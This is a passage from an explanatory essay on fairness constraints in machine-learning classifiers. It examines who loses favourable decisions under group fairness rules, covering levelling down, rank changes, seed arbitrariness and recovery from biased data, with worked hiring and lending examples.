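If the subgroup is not on the list, the 50 women keep a score of 60%. Listing "short-haired women" may not be enough either. If another 50 of the 1,000 have short hair and little experience, and 12 of them would do well, then 60 of the 100 short-haired women would succeed. The group's score of 60% looks accurate, so the algorithm doesn't correct it.

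The algorithm also requires every subgroup on the list to make up at least a minimum share of the population. In a pool of 2,000 people, these 50 women are 2.5%, so a minimum of 5% would exclude them. The minimum exists because small samples are unreliable. If the true success rate in a subgroup is one half and the records include ten of its members, the observed rate will be at least 20 points off about a third of the time. Under the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, halving the minimum size requires almost three times as much data. Adding more subgroups of the same size increases the data requirement much less, though it takes more computing time.

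Multicalibration reduces accuracy little, if at all. A developer can apply it to an existing model, and if it changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate. But multicalibration does not aim to equalise acceptance rates. In the hiring simulation, accurate predictions would depend on experience, so the firm would again accept far fewer women than men.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that a developer could first make a model multicalibrated and then apply a correction such as equalized odds, though they leave the combination to future research. The firm could similarly estimate everyone's chances accurately and then set separate thresholds for women and men. This is essentially the open rule that kept A in her job. Multicalibration does not correct for unfair data either, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes.

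### When a criterion hurts the group it is meant to help

Group criteria can leave the disadvantaged group as a whole worse off, which is a more serious objection than the loss of a few places by people like A. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show how this can happen under equal opportunity. In lending, this criterion requires lenders to give loans to the same share of the people who would repay in each group.

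In one example, a bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The groups are the same size, say 300 people each.

| | Chance of repaying | Loans without a fairness rule | Loans under equal opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged group | 100 people at 100%, 200 at 0% | 100 | 86 |
| Advantaged group | 200 people at 75%, 100 at 25% | 200 | 200 |

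Without a fairness rule, every good borrower in the disadvantaged group gets a loan. In the advantaged group, about 150 of the 175 good borrowers do, or 86%. To make these shares equal, the bank could lend to the advantaged group's 100 weaker applicants, at an expected loss of 125. Refusing about 14 people in the disadvantaged group who are certain to repay is much cheaper, at a cost of 14. This leaves the disadvantaged group, which already had fewer loans, with fewer still, even though the bank uses group membership openly.

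Ben-Porat and colleagues blame a mismatch between equal opportunity, the criterion the regulator required, and what borrowers want. Everyone in the example benefits equally from a loan, but equal opportunity counts only loans to people who repay. By that count, the group with more loans needs help. If the regulator had required demographic parity, which counts every loan, the mismatch would have disappeared.

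They prove that when the criterion matches the real benefits, a bank that maximises its revenue never takes a loan away from anyone in the disadvantaged group. The bank's revenue from each group peaks at the level of lending it would choose freely and does not rise as lending moves further from that level. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two groups' original levels, so the bank raises the lower one.

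The guarantee for individuals holds even if the regulator's measure doesn't match the real benefits exactly, as long as the two agree on which group is disadvantaged. For example, if the regulator's estimates of the benefits are right to within a factor of 1.2, the two are sure to agree when one group's benefits are more than 1.44 times the other's. The theorem assumes that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying and can use group membership, so it doesn't cover the hair-length rule.

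Dropping group membership altogether can be worse. In another of their examples, a feature predicts a higher chance of repayment in one group and a lower chance in the other. Half the people in each group have a two-thirds chance of repaying, and the other half have a one-third chance. A bank that requires at least a 60% chance lends to half of each group if it knows each person's group. If it doesn't know, everyone appears to have a 50% chance, so it lends to nobody, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off.

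### Levelling down

Refusing the 14 good borrowers made the two groups more equal without giving anyone else a loan. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. A method levels down when it makes a better-performing group worse off only to reduce the gap, and that loss is not what allows another group to gain. If the firm has four places, G losing his job to B would not count, because B could not have had the job otherwise.

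The clearest cases are medical. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer can satisfy equal opportunity by making the model miss more cancers in the first group until it detects 70% in both, which makes nobody in the second group healthier. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this harms patients needlessly, fails to show them equal concern, and wastes an opportunity to reduce real inequality. Lowering detection this way also conflicts with many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off or want everyone to have enough.

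They trace the problem to measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. Most methods try to close the gap with as little loss of accuracy as possible, which often involves making the better-off group's results worse. They accept that such levelling down could sometimes be justified, but they think this is rare in practice and find that researchers do not collect the evidence needed to justify it.

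Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group. If the model must detect at least 80% of cancers in each group, the developer has to raise the detection rate for the second group and has no reason to lower it for the first. This may cause more false alarms, so the developer still has to decide whether the improvement is worth them.

A defender of group criteria can accept all of this, because a minimum rate is a group criterion. It uses the same statistics and is just as easy to audit. Individual criteria can also level down. In the earlier example of applicants J and K, the firm cut J's chance of a job from 100% to 20% to satisfy the Lipschitz condition, while K's stayed at zero.

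A minimum rate would still not protect A. If everyone except D and H is qualified and the firm must hire at least two of the three qualified women, it can hire B and C.

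## How many people lose, and who they are

Few papers count how many people in each group gain a favourable decision under a fairness rule and how many lose one. Kim and colleagues do so for the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one neural network for accuracy alone and a second that also had to keep the acceptance rates of women and men within about three percentage points of each other, and compared the two on 16,281 people. Neither network used sex as an input.

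| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the test | 5,421 | 10,860 |
| Unconstrained model accepts | 479 | 2,808 |
| Gained under the constraint | 350 | 86 |
| Lost under the constraint | 13 | 945 |
| Constrained model accepts | 816 | 1,949 |

Of the 958 people who lost a favourable decision, 13 were women, compared with 5 of 43 in Lipton and colleagues' admissions study. Those 13 were 2.7% of the women who had a favourable decision, and 27 times as many women gained one. A third of the men who had one lost it.

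Predicting income from this dataset only loosely resembles a real decision. "Acceptance" here means the model predicts a high income, and the people in the dataset weren't applying for anything. The labels record what people earned in 1994, which may reflect discrimination in pay.

A rule that used everyone's sex could have narrowed the gap by the same amount without any woman losing. It could have accepted 766 more women and left every other decision alone or, if the total number of acceptances had to stay the same, accepted 511 more women and 511 fewer men. The constrained network changed 1,394 decisions, and 99 of them (the 13 women who lost and the 86 men who gained) widened the gap. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) derives a general result for how much parity a limited number of changed decisions can achieve, but that result also requires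 knowing group membership and ignores the effect on accuracy.

### What happens when training protects the order within groups

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such reversals by adding another constraint to the training. Their basic measure takes the share of people who gained and the share who lost in each group, keeps the smaller of the two, and then uses the larger of the groups' results. A directional version, designed for demographic parity, counts only changes that widen the gap between the groups. It takes whichever is larger, the share of the disadvantaged group who lost or the share of the advantaged group who gained.

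On the Adult data, 0.24% of all women lost and 0.79% of all men gained, so the directional measure is 0.008. The men who gained completely determine this figure, which would be the same if no women had lost or if 40 had.

| Training | Women who gained | Women who lost | Men who gained | Men who lost | Total accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity only | 350 | 13 | 86 | 945 | 2,765 |
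| Parity and basic constraint | 239 | 27 | 31 | 1,156 | 2,374 |
| Parity and directional constraint | 224 | 18 | 28 | 1,178 | 2,343 |

This is an improvement by Kim and colleagues' measure, the number of changes that widened the gap, which fell from 99 to 58 with the basic constraint and to 46 with the directional one. Accuracy also rose slightly. But the whole reduction came from changes affecting men. More women lost than under parity alone, and over 100 fewer women gained.

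One possible reason is that both additional constraints made the model accept fewer people. The unconstrained network accepted 3,287 people, and the most heavily constrained one accepted 2,343. An employer with a fixed number of places would have to lower the threshold again, which would change all these counts. The Adult results also come from a single split of the data, so the difference between 13 and 18 women could easily be due to chance.

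The largest directional figure for demographic parity in the paper's main results is 0.153, for a linear model on the COMPAS data, where the groups are racial. This figure is the larger of two shares, averaged over five random splits of the data, and the larger share may have been members of the advantaged group who gained a favourable decision. The share of the disadvantaged group who lost one could therefore be anywhere from zero to 15.3%.

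The basic measure was 0.136 for the same model, which means that, on average across the splits, at least one racial group had at least 13.6% of its members gain and at least 13.6% lose. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 64.1%. On the other three datasets, the directional figure for linear models was between 0.005 and 0.018. How many people gain or lose therefore depends heavily on the data, and a result from Adult is a poor guide to other uses.

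Equal opportunity can also cause many reversals. Among people who did subscribe to the bank's product, the directional measure reached 0.122 for a neural network trained on the bank's marketing data. The additional constraint did not change this figure. Kim and colleagues blame the approximation they used in training, which can improve even when the number of reversals stays the same or rises.

### What group rates can and cannot reveal

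Most comparisons of fairness methods report only each group's acceptance rate, which shows the net change. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the women's rate rose from 8.8% to 15.1%, but these figures don't show that 13 women lost.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight fairness methods to 32 prediction tasks, built from five public datasets and four types of model, and ran each combination 20 times. The disadvantaged group's acceptance rate rose significantly in 164 of the 256 combinations, fell in 8 and did not clearly change in the other 84. The advantaged group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19.

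A fall in the rate guarantees that some members lost. Half of the eight falls came from one method, adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't infer group membership from its predictions. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell in 11 combinations, so in those cases more of its qualified members lost than gained. The study is good evidence that common methods seldom make the disadvantaged group worse off overall on data like these. It provides little evidence about how many of the group's members lose in the 164 cases where its rate rose.

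Chen and colleagues also applied the most effective method to the disadvantaged group alone and left everyone else's decisions unchanged. This protected the advantaged group and raised the overall acceptance rate by only about one percentage point compared with applying the method to everyone. It would not necessarily protect someone like A, because the method can still change decisions within her group.

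The overall acceptance rate can matter more than the gap between groups. Goethals and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets, using neural networks and the default settings of public software. On the Adult dataset, the unconstrained model accepted 24.7% of people, while the fairness methods accepted from 0.5% to 39.3%.

The method that accepted 0.5%, learning fair representations, re-encodes the data to remove information about the group before training. The acceptance rates for women and men were only half a percentage point apart. But about a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women, so the reported rates imply that the women's rate fell from about 7% to less than 0.5%. More than nine in ten of the women whom the unconstrained model accepted must have lost. On Dutch census data, the same method accepted everyone, so nobody lost.

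A less extreme method, the disparate impact remover, adjusts the features to make the groups more alike. On the Adult dataset, it narrowed the gap from 26 percentage points to 16, but by the same calculation the women's rate also fell, from about 7% to about 6.5%. Goethals and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods at the same acceptance rate, since most organisations have a roughly fixed number of places. When the rates differ, a count of the people who lose out combines the effect of choosing different people with the effect of choosing fewer.

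### Changes in rank

Goethals and colleagues solve this by comparing rankings, which don't depend on a threshold. For each group they calculated Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Tau is 1 if the order doesn't change, about 0 if the new order is random and −1 if the order is completely reversed.

| Method | Women, Adult | Black defendants, COMPAS | Women, Dutch census | Non-white students, law school |
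| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Meta fair classifier | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.87 |
| Learning fair representations | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

A tau of 0.73 means that about one pair in seven swapped places on Adult, which is notable because the designers of the disparate impact remover meant it to preserve the order within groups. A tau of −0.87 means that about 94% of pairs swapped, but nobody would use that model, since it was right only 22% of the time on a task where 89% of students pass. Goethals and colleagues did not tune any of the methods, so the worst figures reflect default settings more than what a careful developer would get.

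Three other methods have a tau of exactly 1 because they change only the decisions, not the model's scores. One of them is the equalized odds method that picks people at random, so a woman with a high score can lose her place to a woman with a low one while tau stays at 1. In the Dutch result, by contrast, the order of the women became almost random, but no woman lost because the method accepted everyone. A rank correlation therefore measures how much a method changes the order within a group, and finding out who lost requires a separate count.

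### Which people the methods change

Two methods that close the same gap can disadvantage different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tuned several methods to similar accuracy and parity on five public datasets, then listed the people whose decisions each method changed. In every comparison, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. On a credit dataset, the figure was below 2% for methods that aimed at demographic parity.

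This test is strict because it compares all the methods at once. If four methods affected the same 100 people and the fifth affected a different 100, the overlap would be zero. The methods' scores were also only roughly similar, with accuracy on COMPAS ranging from 62% to 73%. The headline figure may therefore understate how much any two methods agree.

Even so, the methods reached parity in different ways. On the Adult dataset, the unconstrained model accepted 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. A method that changes decisions near the threshold reduced the men's rate to 9.3% and left the women's at 8.8%. Another method, learning fair representations, which Krco and colleagues tuned, brought both rates to between 17% and 18%. The first method lowered the men's rate without raising the women's, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down.

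Krco and colleagues also checked whether individual decisions changed in the expected direction. A change is counter-intuitive if it takes a favourable decision away from a member of the disadvantaged group or gives one to a member of the advantaged group. On the Adult dataset, over 15% of the changes made by the learning fair representations method were counter-intuitive, as were over 37% of those made by exponentiated gradient reduction, which applies the fairness constraint during training. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment on the same dataset, the share was 7%.

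Most of the 37% must have been men who gained. The method changed about 19% of all decisions, so its counter-intuitive changes affected about 7% of people. Only women whom an unconstrained model accepts could lose, and they make up about 3% of this dataset. With learning fair representations, the counter-intuitive changes affected just under 2% of people, so all of them could have been women who lost. Krco and colleagues add that these changes may be side effects of larger adjustments that keep the model accurate.

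When a fairness rule reduces accuracy only slightly, people just above the threshold are most at risk. Krco and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed decisions that the unconstrained model had made with low confidence. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that are almost equally accurate, but finds that decisions about clearer cases also start to change as the developer tolerates more errors. This is consistent with the hair-length simulation, where the rule greatly reduced accuracy and even some of the most experienced women lost their places.

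According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, choosing the fairest of several accurate models tends to change more decisions in the smaller group, because each change has a larger effect on that group's average. If the smaller group is also the disadvantaged one, most of those changes should be gains. But when *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fairness methods on a system that predicts which students need help, two of the implementations treated the smaller group as disadvantaged regardless of its actual results. Such a correction widens the gap when the smaller group already does better.

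Krco and colleagues looked for other characteristics that might identify the people affected. They took the women in the Adult dataset whose decisions changed under only one of two methods, and trained a linear model to predict which method had changed each decision. The model separated the two groups almost perfectly, mainly by marital status, family relationships and education. For men, the distinguishing features in a similar comparison were country of origin and capital gains. But when the researchers retrained the fairness methods, different features separated the groups. An applicant therefore can't tell from the name of a method whether people like her are likely to lose.

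Age made a more consistent difference. Among people younger than about 26 in the Adult dataset, most methods accepted one sex at less than half the rate of the other, even though the ratio of the two rates was above 90% for the whole population. Young women who did not benefit from the rule may have been no worse off than under the unconstrained model, but an overall parity score would not show that the rule had failed to help them.

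### Different people in different training runs

Training a model usually involves some randomness, such as in its starting values or the order of the examples. A developer can change these by changing the random seed, a number unrelated to any applicant. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times on the same data. These are the results for demographic parity on the Adult dataset.

| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
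| --- | --- | --- |
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Changes near the threshold | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learning fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.06% |

The two stable methods adjust the decisions of an existing model, and the other three train a new one. With exponentiated gradient reduction, almost nobody had their decision changed in every run, but on COMPAS the method changed 31.1% of decisions in an average run and 29.7% in all ten runs.

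Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether fairness rules make this kind of arbitrariness worse. They trained ten models to predict the performance of US high school students, varying only the random seed. Without a fairness rule, the models mostly agreed about each student. After the researchers adjusted every model towards equalized odds, the models still agreed on about half the students, but for 20% of students the prediction was close to a coin flip. A student who receives a favourable prediction from every unconstrained model could therefore lose it under one seed and keep it under another.

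Long and colleagues use a model with one feature and one cut-off to explain how adding a fairness rule leaves more room for disagreement. Without the rule, the single most accurate cut-off is 0, where the average difference between the groups' error rates is 0.15. If the developer allows a difference of at most 0.1, that cut-off is ruled out, and two others tie for the highest accuracy. People who fall between those two are accepted or rejected depending on which one the developer happens to use.

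They also prove that equal accuracy across groups puts no useful limit on how much models can disagree about individuals. Ten models can each be wrong about a different 10% of every group. All ten are then equally accurate for each group, but every person gets an answer from one model that differs from the other nine. The researchers constructed this as a worst case, and real models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

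A second experiment used 50,000 records from Brazil's university entrance exam. Fairness methods did very well by the usual measures, reducing the average difference in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the methods made scores more consistent for about half the students and much less consistent for the rest. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing the right method. Using a milder rule may not help, since models under loose and strict limits were about equally arbitrary on the US school data.

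In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency with seven training methods and newer census data. They measured the share of people who get different predictions from at least two models of similar accuracy.

| Dataset | Unconstrained models | Fairness methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 17% | 28–47% |
| Newer US census data, income | 26% | 32–75% |
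| Newer US census data, employment | 14% | 20–49% |
| COMPAS | 93% | 92–100% |

A person counts as affected if even one model gives them a different decision from the others, so these percentages are much higher than the chance that any particular retraining would change someone's decision. The pattern had exceptions, including a method called prejudice remover, which was more consistent than the unconstrained models on some datasets and far less consistent on others.

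The COMPAS row shows why it is hard to count the people a fairness rule harms. If 93% of people get conflicting predictions from unconstrained models alone, whether the rule harmed a given person depends on which unconstrained model the researcher used as the baseline. A count from one pair of models, such as Kim and colleagues' 13 women, includes some people whose decision might have changed on retraining without any fairness rule. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to train many models with and without the rule and compare how often each person is accepted.

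These figures for arbitrariness show that some people lose only because of the random seed used to train the model. An applicant who asks why the rule rejected her may get an answer that would have been different with another seed. The figures don't show how many of the affected people belong to the disadvantaged group, or how many lose rather than gain.

Long and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their scores. With 30 models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on the US school data, the averaged scores were about as consistent as those of single unconstrained models. The averaged models still met the fairness target in the experiments, although the researchers could not prove they always would. Averaging takes more computing and makes each decision depend less on luck, but it doesn't make the decision more favourable. If most of the models rank A below women with longer hair,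 the averaged model will reject her every time.

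## When a changed order within a group is a correction

A woman who drops below another woman under a fairness rule has a grievance only if the old ranking was right. The unconstrained model learned that ranking from past decisions, and people usually add a fairness rule because those decisions were biased. Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection that it makes no sense to call a fair model unfair for departing from an unacceptable one. Their reply depends on their assumption that past bias did not affect the order of people within the same group.

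### If bias left the order intact

Goethals and colleagues work out what follows if the assumption is true. They imagine a fair world in which everyone has some chance of a good outcome, and compare these fair chances with the scores of the best possible model trained on biased data. The best rules in the fair world accept everyone whose fair chance is above some cut-off. They prove when a separate cut-off for each group, applied to the biased scores, can reproduce all these rules. Within each group, the bias must keep people in the order of their fair chances and give equal scores to people with equal chances.

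Suppose one woman has a higher biased score than another but a lower fair chance. A fair cut-off between their two chances accepts the second woman and rejects the first, which no cut-off on the biased scores can do. If the bias reverses no pair, the women above any fair cut-off also have the highest biased scores.

The example of women who earn 10% less than men with the same education meets the condition, because more education always means a higher score within each sex. Setting the women's cut-off at 90% of the men's removes the women's disadvantage, wherever the men's cut-off is. Moving a woman with 24 years of education above a woman with 26 would correct nothing, because prejudice lowered both women's scores by the same 10%. The condition would still hold if the discount varied, say from 5% at the bottom of the scale to 30% at the top, as long as more education still brought a higher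 score.

Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, show that several common ideas about fairness depend on the same condition. One of these ideas is that any change that makes a model more accurate for a single group on the biased data would also make it more accurate for that group in the fair world. Developers rely on this when they choose the most accurate of several equally fair models. If they then use a method that reorders people within a group, they contradict their own assumption.

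Favier and Calders also criticise theorems showing that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to satisfy a group criterion. They call the conclusion tautological because the theorems measure accuracy on the biased data. In the fair world, separate thresholds are best only if the bias preserved the order within each group.

### If bias followed appearance

Favier and Calders give an example in which the condition fails. A model that screens CVs favours men. It scores a man who writes about himself in the third person above one who writes in the first person, because the repeated "he" makes his sex easier to detect. Raising the second man's score would be fair, even though it changes the order among men.

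A similar bias could have favoured applicant A. Suppose the figures for the eight applicants are ratings by past managers, not years of experience. The managers rated men accurately but took women less seriously the more feminine they looked, deducting 0.3 points for each centimetre of a woman's hair.

| Applicant | Hair (cm) | Recorded rating | Points deducted | Accurate rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
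| A (woman) | 2 | 14 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| B (woman) | 42 | 5 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| C (woman) | 42 | 4 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| D (woman) | 37 | 3 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| E (man) | 12 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| F (man) | 12 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| G (man) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| H (man) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The deductions are implausibly large, but they allow a direct comparison with the original example. The managers deducted almost nothing from A's rating because she looked least like their idea of a woman. Her recorded rating is far above the other women's, but her accurate rating is only the third highest among them. The hair-length rule, which adds 0.3 points per centimetre, puts the women in the right order, so A has no grounds to complain about losing out to B and C. Separate thresholds now give the wrong result because they can't select C without also selecting A, whose recorded rating is ten points higher.

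The hair-length rule still treats A unfairly in one respect. Because it is group-blind, it also gives each man 3.6 points for his 12 centimetres of hair, which never lowered his rating. That puts F two points ahead of A, although her accurate rating is higher than his. Using accurate ratings, the firm would hire A, B, C and E if it had four jobs. If it had three, it would hire B, C and E, and A would lose the place that the recorded ratings gave her. That loss would not count as a harm if the baseline is a model trained on unbiased data.

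### Which constraint recovers the accurate rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate by undoing bias in its training data. They studied two forms of bias. In under-representation bias, some qualified members of the disadvantaged group are missing from the records, and in the most general version unqualified members may be missing too. In labelling bias, the records list some qualified members in that group as unqualified. Both affect people at random, whatever their other features. They assume that the model may use group membership and that the data on the advantaged group are accurate. They also assume that the most accurate rule accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly.

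Their main result is that equal opportunity can recover the most accurate rule. Suppose there are 200 men and 100 women. The most accurate rule accepts half of each group and is correct for 80% of both the people it accepts and those it rejects, so 40 of the 50 women it accepts are qualified. If past decisions mislabelled a random half of all qualified women as unqualified, only 20 of those 50 would be recorded as qualified, so a model trained only for accuracy would reject every woman.

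Equal opportunity prevents this. The best rule accepts 80% of the qualified men and 20 of the 25 women still recorded as qualified, which is also 80%, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. A model that rejected every woman could satisfy it only by rejecting every qualified man too. According to the records, rejecting the 50 women would avoid ten errors, but rejecting the 100 men would add 60.

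Blum and Stangl prove that this works for almost any amount of either bias, or both, if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. It can fail outside those limits. For example, if the groups are the same size, the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, and the records mislabel more than about 57% of qualified women, then rejecting everybody looks more accurate than the best rule.

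Other corrections work less often. Equalized odds can recover the best rule when records are missing, but not when labels are wrong. In the example, the records list 75 women as unqualified and the best rule accepts 30 of them. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be 40% for women and 20% for men, which violates equalized odds. Reweighting, which gives more weight to women recorded as qualified, can correct either bias alone but may fail when both occur. If 50 of 200 women are qualified, the records might omit 100 unqualified women and mislabel 25 qualified ones. A quarter of the recorded women would still appear qualified, which matches the true share, so reweighting would change nothing.

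Demographic parity fails when records are missing. If half of the women are qualified but half of those qualified women are missing from the records, a flawless rule accepts only a third of the recorded women. Raising that share to the men's rate would admit unqualified women. Blum and Stangl report similar problems with wrong labels, but in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later derived conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best rule. The example of 300 people meets those conditions.

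Sharma and Deshpande also show that all these biases preserve the order within each group, so the recovery results are evidence for adjusting thresholds, not for reordering people. The results depend on the bias being random within the group.

Suppose half of the women have long hair, hair length is unrelated to qualifications, and the records mislabel every qualified woman with long hair and no one else. The number of mislabelled women is the same as before. Now consider a model that accepts the 25 short-haired women whom the best rule accepts, and no other women. They include 20 of the 25 women whom the records list as qualified, so on the biased data the model satisfies equal opportunity and appears more accurate than the best rule. But it rejects every woman with long hair, including 25 who are qualified. Demographic parity doesn't help either. If half of the women must be accepted, the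 most accurate model on these records adds the other 25 short-haired women, only five of whom are qualified, and still rejects every woman with long hair.

### Telling the two cases apart

Past decisions alone can fit both explanations. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) derives checks for whether a given kind of bias could have produced a dataset. One of the paper's invented datasets has these success rates.

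| Degree | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bachelor's | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Master's | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Doctorate | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If a man and a woman with the same degree deserve the same chance, random mislabelling within each sex can't explain the table, because women fall behind only at master's level. If the men's rates are also accurate, the bias has put women with master's degrees below equally deserving women with doctorates. But if we assume only that equal shares of men and women deserve success overall, random mislabelling can explain the table, and the women's order may be correct. The table can't confirm either assumption about the fair world. Favier and colleagues add that the checks require exact success rates, which are hard to obtain in practice.

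A better test uses a measure of merit that the suspected bias could not have affected. Favier and colleagues cite a US health-care algorithm that used medical costs as a measure of need. Researchers compared patients with the same risk score and found that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients. This revealed a bias between groups, and a similar comparison within a group could reveal a distorted order. Among women with the same rating from their managers, a researcher could check whether those with long hair do better on a skills test marked anonymously. If they do, the ratings undervalued them, but if hair length makes no difference, the hair-length rule has no bias of this kind to correct.

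Researchers could also run an experiment in which managers rate CVs that differ only in how strongly they suggest the applicant is a woman. Later job performance is weaker evidence, because the same managers may assess it and the firm never observes it for the women it rejected.

Developers can also test a correction before using it. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes software that treats a dataset as unbiased, adds a chosen bias to the training portion and tests the resulting model on the untouched portion. The bias can target members of a group who share some other feature, such as women with long hair. This shows whether a method would correct a suspected bias, but not whether the original data contain that bias.

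### What a reordering method has to show

Lower accuracy on the recorded data doesn't prove that a new order is wrong. In a workshop paper, Favier and Calders (2024) argue that anyone who believes the data are biased should also doubt them as a measure of a model's quality. But a developer could use this argument to defend almost any reordering, and so still needs positive evidence for a particular one.

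Some of the changes in rank that Goethals and colleagues measured would be very hard to defend as corrections. On the Adult dataset, the unconstrained model ranked a random high-earning woman above a random low-earning one 81% of the time. With the developers' default version of learning fair representations, the figure fell to 50%, which is what a random order would give. Even if prejudice distorted the original ranking, a random order wouldn't correct it. The disparate impact remover raised the figure to 82%, so its new order is at least no worse by the recorded outcomes.

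Lipton and colleagues' experiments do not support the idea that the women who lost their places had earlier benefited from bias. In the hair-length simulation, the firm's past decisions depended only on experience, so hair length had given nobody an advantage. In the study of master's applicants, the researchers randomly relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. This cut every woman's recorded chance of admission by the same proportion, so the order among the women did not change.

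Goethals and colleagues accept that an organisation may have a practical reason to use methods that reorder people, because it may not know each person's group or may not be allowed to use it. It then cannot set separate thresholds for each group, and reducing the gap means accepting a changed order. Favier and Calders (2025) argue in *From Implicit to Explicit Assumptions* that it is difficult to choose the right model without stating what one assumes about the bias. A developer who defends a new order as a correction should therefore say which members of the group the data undervalued, and show that the method moves those people up. If a group-blind method penalises women who resemble men, the developer needs evidence that past decisions favoured those women over equally qualified women who did not resemble men.

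## Whether anyone can say which people are alike

The hair-length rule is unfair to applicant A if similarity between applicants depends only on experience, but not if it also depends on hair length. An individual fairness criterion can't protect her until someone decides which features matter and by how much. Researchers have tried to work this out from experts' knowledge, past outcomes, ordinary people's judgements about pairs of cases, and causal models of how group membership affects people.

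### Experts and past outcomes

Dwork and colleagues hoped that some fields would already have suitable measures of similarity, and pointed to a system for diagnosing heart patients. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) doubts that a measure built for diagnosis would include the moral judgements that fairness requires. Data on test scores and later grades would help an admissions expert decide how far to adjust scores for unequal access to test preparation, but the decision is partly moral.

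The people who use a similarity measure also need to understand it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes workshops on a tool for checking the fairness of loan decisions. Participants liked comparing individual applications, but they didn't understand how the tool calculated similarity.

A developer could instead train a model to find which features predict the outcome, and count people as similar if they match on those features. This would work in the hair-length simulation, where the firm's past decisions depended only on experience, so the measure would ignore hair length. It would fail if past managers had marked women down for having long hair. Hair length would then help predict the managers' ratings, and the measure would treat two equally able women as different because one had longer hair.

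Dwork and colleagues also suggested considering how people themselves want to be compared. Eva objects that someone from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about society might choose a measure that ignores racial bias. It would be strange to call a biased decision fair because of that choice.

### Building a measure from a judge's answers

People who can't write down a formula for similarity may still recognise it in particular cases. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) shows how to build a measure of similarity from such judgements. The judge is someone who knows the field, has no explicit biases and answers honestly. The judge sometimes compares people, such as by saying whether person F or person B is more like person E, and sometimes gives a number, such as how far apart E and B are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento assumes that numbers are much harder to give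 consistently than comparisons, so the method uses few of them.

The developer picks a reference person and uses comparison questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person. The judge then gives numerical distances for the first and last people on the list. If these differ by more than a permitted error, the developer splits the list in half and repeats the step for each half. Otherwise, everyone in that part of the list is assigned the first person's distance. The estimated distance between any two people is the difference between their distances from the reference person.

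Suppose the judge cares only about experience and counts each year as 1/12. E is the reference person and the permitted error is 0.3. About a dozen comparisons put the applicants in the order E, A, F, G, B, C, D, H. The judge puts H at a distance of 1 from E, so the list splits after G. The judge then puts G at 0.25 and B at 0.83. After these three numerical answers, neither half needs splitting again, so E, A, F and G all get a distance of 0, and the other four get 0.83. The resulting measure treats A and E as identical, so it rules out the hair-length rule with a random cut-off, which gave E a better chance than A.

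The method relies on the triangle inequality, under which two people can't be closer together than the difference between their distances from a third person. The method therefore never overestimates a distance by more than the permitted error, and an underestimate only makes the fairness condition stricter. The developer can remove any overestimate by subtracting the permitted error from every estimate.

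Underestimates can still be large. If A is the reference person, E and F are each one year away from her, so they look identical even though they are two years apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Suppose everyone has at least 4% of the population within 0.02 of them. By Ilvento's bound, 156 randomly chosen reference people are enough, with 95% probability, to preserve at least half the true distance for every pair at least 0.24 apart.

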